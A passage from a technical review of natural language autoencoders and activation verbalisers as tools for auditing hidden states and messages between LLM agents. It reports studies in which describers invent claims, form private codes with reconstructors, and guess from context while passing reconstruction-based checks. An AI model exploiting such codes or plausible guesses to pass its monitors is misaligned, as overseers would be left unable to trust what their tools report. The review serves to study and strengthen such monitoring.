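| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The describer whose training started with falsehoods did almost as well at the rebuilding task, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training on rebuilding error also made the normal describer's claims less plausible. A reader could hardly infer the elevenfold difference in plausibility from the 0.02 difference in FVE.

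The experimenters suggest two possible causes. The first is that a few true fragments may account for most of the score. Even when told to make everything up, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the hidden state comes from that last position. In a side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, scored 0.67. The second is that the false claims may themselves convey information. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about cooking and another about law, the reconstructor can learn to recognise the subject from the falsehood. Both causes could be present, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

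The study was also small. The experimenters used one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in the configuration they started from. Their normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, even though its FVE was higher (0.70 compared with 0.61). A larger model with more data might separate true starts from false ones better.

The problem persists in larger models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Between 76% and 93% of the descriptions' claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Some of these claims may be guesses about what comes next, which could accurately reflect the model's expectations. Despite the unsupported claims, a judge that saw only a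 description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

One of the paper's examples shows how false claims can be informative. The text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but two of the surnames resemble the right one, and the description correctly conveys that the text is about somebody's real name.

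Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models. The FVE rose together with an index that combines unsupported claims and writing defects, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Both tend to rise as training continues, so the correlations don't show that better rebuilding causes more unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their models. Training on rebuilding error didn't make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

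### Private codes

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives direct evidence of a private code. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so the truth was known exactly, and then trained NLAs on the models' hidden states. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The description placed her at a market with a mirror, but the state rebuilt from it still scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

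To find out which words mattered, Dingeto changed one claim $c$ at a time and measured

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $r$ is the rebuilding score and $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with only that claim altered. Changing the true name "Mia" lowered the score by 0.01. Changing the false words "market" and "mirror" lowered it by 0.10 and 0.11. Another false word, "paint", was worth 0.14, although it described an activity that the story had not reached when the state was read, so the state could not have contained it. The describer and reconstructor had turned these words into signals for something else.

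Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard training runs. Dingeto exposed them by replacing the original reconstructor with one that had never seen the describer's output. The coded words affected the score in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in 8% to 23% with the new one. True claims still affected the score with the new reconstructor, so the drop wasn't simply because it was worse at reconstruction.

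A paraphrase test could easily miss such a code. If "market" stands for a forest, rewording it as "bazaar" may preserve the signal, because the code depends on the word's meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found small losses after paraphrasing, which is good evidence against signals hidden in punctuation or odd phrasing but much weaker evidence against consistent falsehoods.

Dingeto found a different problem in a released NLA based on Qwen2.5-7B. Its average score was 0.84, yet changing a specific claim noticeably affected the score in only about 2% of 1,517 cases. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. The edits also have to be small, because the apparent share rose about sevenfold when one editing model changed more than the target claim. Descriptions kept 89% of the score when paraphrased, 37% when their words were shuffled, and 4% when their content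 words were masked. The score evidently depended mostly on the general meaning. Dingeto concludes that many of the specific facts were never in the hidden state, so the describer could not have read them from it.

### Identifying a state without settling what is true of it

Denamganaï attributes these failures to the training, which tests only whether a description identifies its state. A person overseeing a model needs to know which of two competing descriptions of the same state is true, and the training never compares such descriptions.

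The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and real conversations. For each candidate description $c$, Denamganaï rebuilt a state and measured its similarity to the original:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(\hat h(c),\, h\big)$$

This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the describer and the calculation uses the original state, which a human overseer can't read.

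In each of 40 conversations, the state's own description was compared with eight descriptions of other conversations, and it scored better in all 320 comparisons. It was then compared with fluent versions of itself that differed in one claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". Over 35 conversations, it scored better 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, which is compatible with guessing. When a word was replaced mechanically, without making sure that the claim became false, the rate was between 48% and 51%. The score may weakly reflect whether a claim is true, but far too weakly for checking an order.

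The geometry explains why one false word costs so little. The rebuilt state was typically about 22 degrees away from the original. Changing one token moved it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating these angles as short distances, the new error is

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

which is 0.06 degrees more than before. Denamganaï measured the same average increase for descriptions with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. A true description in new words therefore looked worse than a false one in nearly the same words.

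Wording from an outside model doesn't seem to explain the result. When such a model reworded a description, it typically did 2.1% as much damage as substituting a description from another conversation. Shuffling the words did 15.2% as much. This is consistent with the small loss that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, because they shuffled whole bullet points and left the sentences intact. In 5% of cases, though, the outside model's rewording did more than 25% as much damage as the substitution, and nothing in the text showed which cases those would be.

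An important weakness of the study is its assumption, which Denamganaï states, that the describer's own text is true. Many claims in such descriptions are unsupported, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, leaving no true one for any method to pick. The sample is also small, and every claim concerned the conversation's content, not the model's plans. The result is best read as evidence that the reconstructor barely responds to single-claim changes. A different way of reading the reconstructor's output might work better. In a preliminary test, a small trained probe separated original descriptions from reworded ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the similarity score. But the rewording kept the meaning, so this doesn't show that the probe can detect a false claim, and Denamganaï hasn't yet tried it on the fluent false versions.

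### Changing what training rewards

One remedy is to reward factual accuracy directly. In an experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, a researcher added a reward for the share of names, numbers and quotations in the description that also appear in the original text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while the FVE barely moved, from 0.413 to 0.419. At least for this model, the describer could become more accurate without making the rebuilds worse.

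The same researcher found that swapping all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the FVE by 0.219, three times as much as rewriting its topics and style. Dingeto changed only one claim at a time, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 2% figure. Several false names may convey the same thing, so that the FVE drops substantially only when all of them are changed.

The fact reward checks only for exact matches, so a description could use the right names and still misstate who did what. For messages, the check would also have to use facts known to be in the message rather than names found in the sender's input. For example, if a planner reads about docks 1 to 4 and sends the robot an order that mentions only dock 3, a check based on the planner's input would reward a translation that mentions dock 2.

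Denamganaï proposes training the describer and reconstructor to score true descriptions above similar but false ones, which would reward them for making the distinction an overseer needs. Nobody has reported results from this yet.

Lek and colleagues instead change what the reconstructor does. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the states that fit a description, the lowest average error any reconstructor can reach is

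$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

because every state has length 1. Suppose the state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but left and right average to zero, so the best error stays at 2 and this true, useful statement earns nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state and asks it to remove the noise with the description's help. "Horizontal" is then useful, because it rules out candidates that the noise has made hard to distinguish. Across three models, this kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. However, Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording.

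Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its hidden states. In the story experiments, new describers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% to 46% of the words they stated were true, compared with about 6% without the extra training. A developer could train a planner this way before deployment to keep its dock numbers readable. This would protect only the facts chosen in advance, and the effect faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the extra objective.

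Dingeto also simulated someone who replaces a true word with whichever false one allows the best reconstruction of the original. This avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random false word. A translator that keeps its best-scoring wording could choose such false words by accident.

### A round trip for agent messages

Nobody seems to have tried a round trip on messages between LLM agents, so these results on single states are the best guide to how it would work there. Its main advantage is that it could expose omissions that behavioural tests miss. If the translation of "take the crate to dock 3, then recharge" leaves out the second order, the rebuilt message should be less accurate, even if nobody checks whether the robot recharges.

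But the score weights content by how much it changes the numbers, not by how much it matters. Suppose, with invented figures, the dock accounts for 6% of the variation between a planner's messages, and the four docks are equally common and equally far apart. A translation that leaves out the dock but is otherwise perfect would score 0.94, well above any score in Anthropic's paper, yet the robot would have to guess which dock to go to.

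The result also depends on how the re-encoder was trained. A re-encoder trained on squared error learns to output the average of the messages that went with a given translation. If it trains with a translator that names docks at random, it learns to ignore dock names. If it trains with a translator that consistently swaps them, it learns the swap. With everything else perfect, the average scores would be:

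| Translation of an order for dock 3 | Re-encoder trained separately on correct translations | Re-encoder trained with a translator that names docks at random | Re-encoder trained with a translator that always writes "dock 1" for dock 3, and vice versa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dock 3" | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| No dock mentioned | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Dock 1" | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With the separate re-encoder, the penalty for naming the wrong dock is 0.16, because the squared distance between any two docks is 8/3 of the variance, and 8/3 × 0.06 = 0.16. Only this re-encoder ranks the three translations correctly. Joint training can hide a false claim by training the re-encoder to ignore it, and can even reward a false claim by giving it a private meaning.

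Freezing the translator before training the re-encoder wouldn't solve this, because the re-encoder could still learn the translator's habits from its output. The re-encoder should instead learn from English translations that the translator had no part in writing. An experimenter could give the planner known orders, collect the resulting messages, and pair them with correct translations. Some of these translations should leave out the dock, so that the re-encoder also learns how to handle incomplete ones.

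If the translator can't learn without a reward for rebuilding the original, the experimenter can train it with one re-encoder and test it with another. A large gap between their scores would suggest that the translator and the training re-encoder share a private code. In Dingeto's standard runs, the gap was 0.17 to 0.38. A gap could also arise because the test re-encoder is weaker, so the experimenter should first check that it responds correctly to changes in true dock numbers. The two re-encoders should also have different base models if possible, since two copies of the same model may share tendencies from their original training.

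A high score from an independent re-encoder would be good evidence that the translation's ordinary meaning distinguishes this message from most others, but it wouldn't confirm each clause. To test "dock 3", the experimenter should compare the score with those of translations that differ only in the dock, and check that the rebuilding error is small enough for the difference to show. An invented clause such as "the crate is fragile" will lower the score if the planner's messages sometimes encode fragility, because the re-encoder will then add it to the rebuilt message. If they never do, there is no encoding of fragility for the re-encoder to add, so the invented clause won't lower the score.

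The score also can't show what the receiver used. To find out, the experimenter has to deliver the rebuilt message and watch what the robot does. This makes the round trip the sufficiency test for translations. The failed replacement on Opus 4.6 is a reason to test the re-encoder on known orders first, since a rebuilt message can score as close to the original and still not work.

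## Activation verbalisation: when the translator answers from its own knowledge

A natural language autoencoder's description of a hidden state can include false claims that still help to rebuild the state. It can also mislead with a true claim that came from the describer's own knowledge rather than from the state. Any translator built on a language model has this second problem, because the model has broad knowledge of the world and often of the agents' task.

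Activation verbalisation uses one language model (the describer) to put the hidden states of another (the target) into words. A describer is an obvious choice for translating latent messages. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether describers reveal anything about the target beyond the text the target has just read.

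Li and colleagues tested two methods. Patchscopes takes the hidden state of a single token and inserts it into the describer's processing of a prompt such as "The official currency of x", in place of the x. It needs no training if both models are the same. They inserted the state at each of the describer's layers in turn and counted a success if any of the answers was right, so a 32-layer model had 32 attempts. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describer on questions and answers about hidden states. The describer then receives the states of every token at one layer and has one attempt.

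### What the input text gives away

The first experiment used six sets of factual questions from earlier work. The target might read "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the describer had to name the country's currency. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the same phrase and question but no hidden states. The average scores were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
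|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

With Llama, LIT scored higher than the baseline when asked which sport an athlete plays (0.84 to 0.76) and lower when asked which country a food comes from (0.45 to 0.58). Because the two tie on average, a high score on these questions is no evidence that a describer read anything beyond the input text, though LIT may still have done so.

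In the second experiment, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's hidden states, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. With the states of every token, the reconstructions were nearly perfect (a BLEU score of 95 out of 100), and the answers again averaged 0.64. With only one token's state, the reconstructions resembled the original in form but got details wrong. For example, the reconstruction of "Released in the United States on May 2, 2003" gave the date as September 23, 2003. Even so, the answers averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes with all its attempts and about 0.1 for Patchscopes with a single attempt.

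A describer could therefore succeed by working out what text the target read and answering from that, which researchers call text inversion. If a KV cache carries the sender's prompt to the receiver, an accurate translation should include that prompt, so recovering the text isn't always a fault for agent messages. It is a problem when an auditor wants to know what the sender concluded from the prompt and the translator draws the conclusion itself.

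### Two models that know different things

To separate the target's knowledge from the describer's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and fine-tuned targets on biographies of them and interviews with them. The target then read only "My name is" and a name, and the describer had to give the person's country, favourite food and so on. There were three versions of the facts. These are the scores for country, with Llama models:

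| Facts the target learned | Example | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the name | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled between people | Mohammad Aziz, from France | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Entirely made up | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's answers about the country were guesses based on the name. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, LIT's answers matched those facts 3% of the time and the original, stereotypical ones 94% of the time. LIT seems to read the target well only if we look at the first row alone.

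The describers may have scored zero on made-up facts partly because the target's hidden states held little of the relevant information. The target had learned the facts, since it gave the right country 86% of the time when asked directly, but its states may not have contained the country while it read "My name is Gravos Brixuna". On a similar set of made-up facts with ten or fewer possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained on the states was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

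The reverse experiment avoids that doubt. Li and colleagues trained the describer on the made-up facts but not the target. A describer that only reported the target's knowledge would have scored zero, but across the six questions LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. When both models had been trained on the made-up world, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. The target's knowledge made no visible difference, though the comparison is rough because the second test used people who weren't in the describer's training data.

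### Describers that do read something

Later describers have done better. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million varied examples and rebuilt the shuffled test with 100 people. Their open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained describer, and a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They also tested targets that hint at a secret word without saying it. The describer named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The answers weren't in the text, so the describers must have read some of them from the states. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their describers often guess wrong and give no sign of uncertainty.

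Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, found that these describers often ignored differences between states. They gave a target problems about, for example, a swimming pool, with or without the measurements needed to solve them. They collected 54 harmless fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared word for word in its reasoning either way, though the target's state should have differed. The describer gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. In another test, it predicted "10" and "12" for every arithmetic problem, including one whose answer was −8369. However, it could detect that someone had nudged the target towards talking like a pirate before the change showed in the target's text.

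Part of the poor record comes from how answers are scored. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that the describer tends to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. This kept its accuracy at 50% on a test of whether a model was deferring to its user. But 83% of the time, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a true case than for a false one. It seems that current describers mix reading with guessing, and that their wording doesn't show which is which.

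### A guess that passes

A translator of agent messages has even more to guess from, since it may know the agents' instructions, their tools and what such agents usually say. Suppose that in 90 of 100 messages, a planner says to take a crate of glassware to dock 3, because that dock has padded shelves. In the other 10, dock 3 is blocked, so the planner says dock 1. A translator that knows the warehouse rules but never looks at a message writes "take the crate to dock 3" every time.

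If the robot knows the rules too, it will usually go to dock 3 with or without a message, so the guess passes a sufficiency test. As with the robot that acted out of habit, the lack of a difference would show that the test is uninformative.

Now suppose the robot doesn't know the rules. With no message it picks one of the four docks at random. With an order, it goes to the named dock 91% of the time and to each of the others 3% of the time. If re-encoding is perfect, the guess costs nothing on the 90 routine messages and 0.91 − 0.03 = 0.88 on each of the 10 exceptions, so the average sufficiency drop is 0.088. The null difference is 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66, and the normalised score is

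$$1 - \frac{0.088}{0.66} \approx 0.87$$

A translator that ignores every message thus scores 0.87 out of 1, even though the robot depends on the messages completely. Comprehensiveness doesn't detect this, because erasing the dock from the message changes the robot's behaviour whichever dock the translator named. The 10 messages the translator gets wrong are the ones in which something unusual happened, and an auditor probably needs those most.

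### Controls for the translator

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest three controls. In the glassware example, a translator that reads perfectly and one that only guesses would give these results:

| What the translator gets | Reads the message | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the right message | Names the ordered dock 100% of the time | 90% |
| The rules and no message | 90% at best | 90% |
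| The rules for glassware and a message that orders dock 1 | "Dock 1" | "Dock 3" |
| The rules and a message that names a dock drawn at random | 100% | 25% |

Withholding the message measures how much the context gives away. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends a check of this kind for all future tests of such describers. If $A$ is the translator's accuracy with the message and $A_0$ its accuracy without, the share of the possible improvement that it achieves is

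$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

When $A_0$ is 90%, a translator that is right 98% of the time achieves only 80% (0.08/0.10) of the accuracy that reading could add.

The baseline has to be strong. Li and colleagues counted only answers that appeared within 20 tokens, which penalised their text-only model for being wordy. The baseline also needs as many attempts as the translator. On the shuffled facts, Patchscopes scored 0.24 for favourite sport and 0.27 for favourite board game, which looked like evidence that it was reading the states. When Li and colleagues gave a model with no access to the states the same number of guesses, it scored 0.19 on both. Leaving the message slot empty may also change how the translator behaves, so an ordinary model with the same context is worth running as a second baseline.

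The auditor's question is also part of the context. When Li and colleagues prompted LIT with the claim that the currency "must be" the shekel, its output agreed, although the state came from the phrase about the New Zealand coin. The baseline should therefore get the question in the same words.

Giving the translator a mismatched message tests whether its output follows the message or the context. The two audits gave such messages to the receiver instead, and a translator can fail this control even if the receiver passes. The control also reveals stock phrases. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), each fine-tuned model had its own associated word. One describer used "book" in 40% of its outputs about models associated with other words, so its success on the "book" model was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

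The same comparison works clause by clause. If "handle with care" appears whichever message the translator gets, it probably comes from the context, though it could still be true of the message. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) supports looking for such clauses. It reports that sign-language translation systems hallucinated more when their output depended less on the video. But a message that conflicts with its context is an odd input, and a translator that normally relies on the message might rely on the context instead. Changing the dock in the planner's own instructions is again the better option.

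Facts that nobody can guess, such as the random strings in the registry task, give the clearest evidence of reading. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested describers on one-sentence summaries of patients. A model given no information got the patient's sex right 70% of the time but never the name. Three describers trained to answer questions almost always got the sex right, but they invented a name in 87% to 99% of cases. The paper's own describer writes out what it finds before anyone asks a question, and a separate model then answers from that text. This describer invented names in only 6% to 10% of cases, but it hardly ever recovered the right one, so it had learned to leave names out rather than to read them.

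Random facts show that a translator can read a message when it has no alternative, but it may still guess when guessing is easy. An experimenter can get around this by hiding random choices in routine messages. For example, the planner could choose the dock at random for a few ordinary crates of glassware, with nothing in the context to indicate it. More generally, as Denamganaï argues, a monitor with access to internal states can outperform one with only the transcript on claims that the transcript doesn't settle, so those are the claims to test.

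### When the translator and the sender know the same things

None of these controls can show where a claim came from if the sender and the translator would both have thought of it. Suppose the planner's message contains only "dock 3", and the translator writes "take the crate to dock 3, because the glass could break". Without the message, the translator might give the same reason, which shows that the reason is easy to guess but not that the message lacked it. If the message is changed to "dock 1", the translator might write "because dock 3 is blocked". The reason then changes with the message, as it would if the translator were reading it there, even though the translator read only the dock number and supplied the reason itself. Choosing docks at random doesn't help, because the reason comes from common knowledge, which the experimenter can't randomise.

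Jakkli and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3, a Chinese model that avoids topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The describer was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it contained the same knowledge. When its description said that the target was hiding something, they couldn't tell whether this came from the target's hidden states. An ordinary Qwen given only the conversation did about as well on most prompts. On some topics the describer revealed more without the hidden states, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship.

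Asking the translator several times does not solve this problem. Bauer and colleagues had a describer name each secret word ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. The filter works because wild guesses vary from one attempt to the next. A translator that draws on its own knowledge that glass breaks will give the same reason all ten times, so the filter will keep that answer.

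Using a different model as the translator reduces the overlap. This worked badly for Li and colleagues, whose Ministral describer averaged only about 0.08 with LIT when it read Llama's states. It has since become practical, and Zhao and colleagues got slightly better results reading Llama's states with a smaller Qwen model (0.62) than with Llama itself (0.61). But models from different companies all learn many of the same facts from the web, such as that glass is fragile.

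A more direct approach is to change what the sender knows, as Li and colleagues did with their shuffled biographies. An experimenter could fine-tune the planner to believe that dock 3 is the refrigerated dock, then collect its messages. If the translator still explains an order for dock 3 by citing the padded shelves, it is supplying its own reason. If it mentions refrigeration, and nothing else in its context reveals the new belief, the belief must have come from the message. This tests only the beliefs the experimenter thought to change, and the fine-tuning may also change the planner's messages in other ways.
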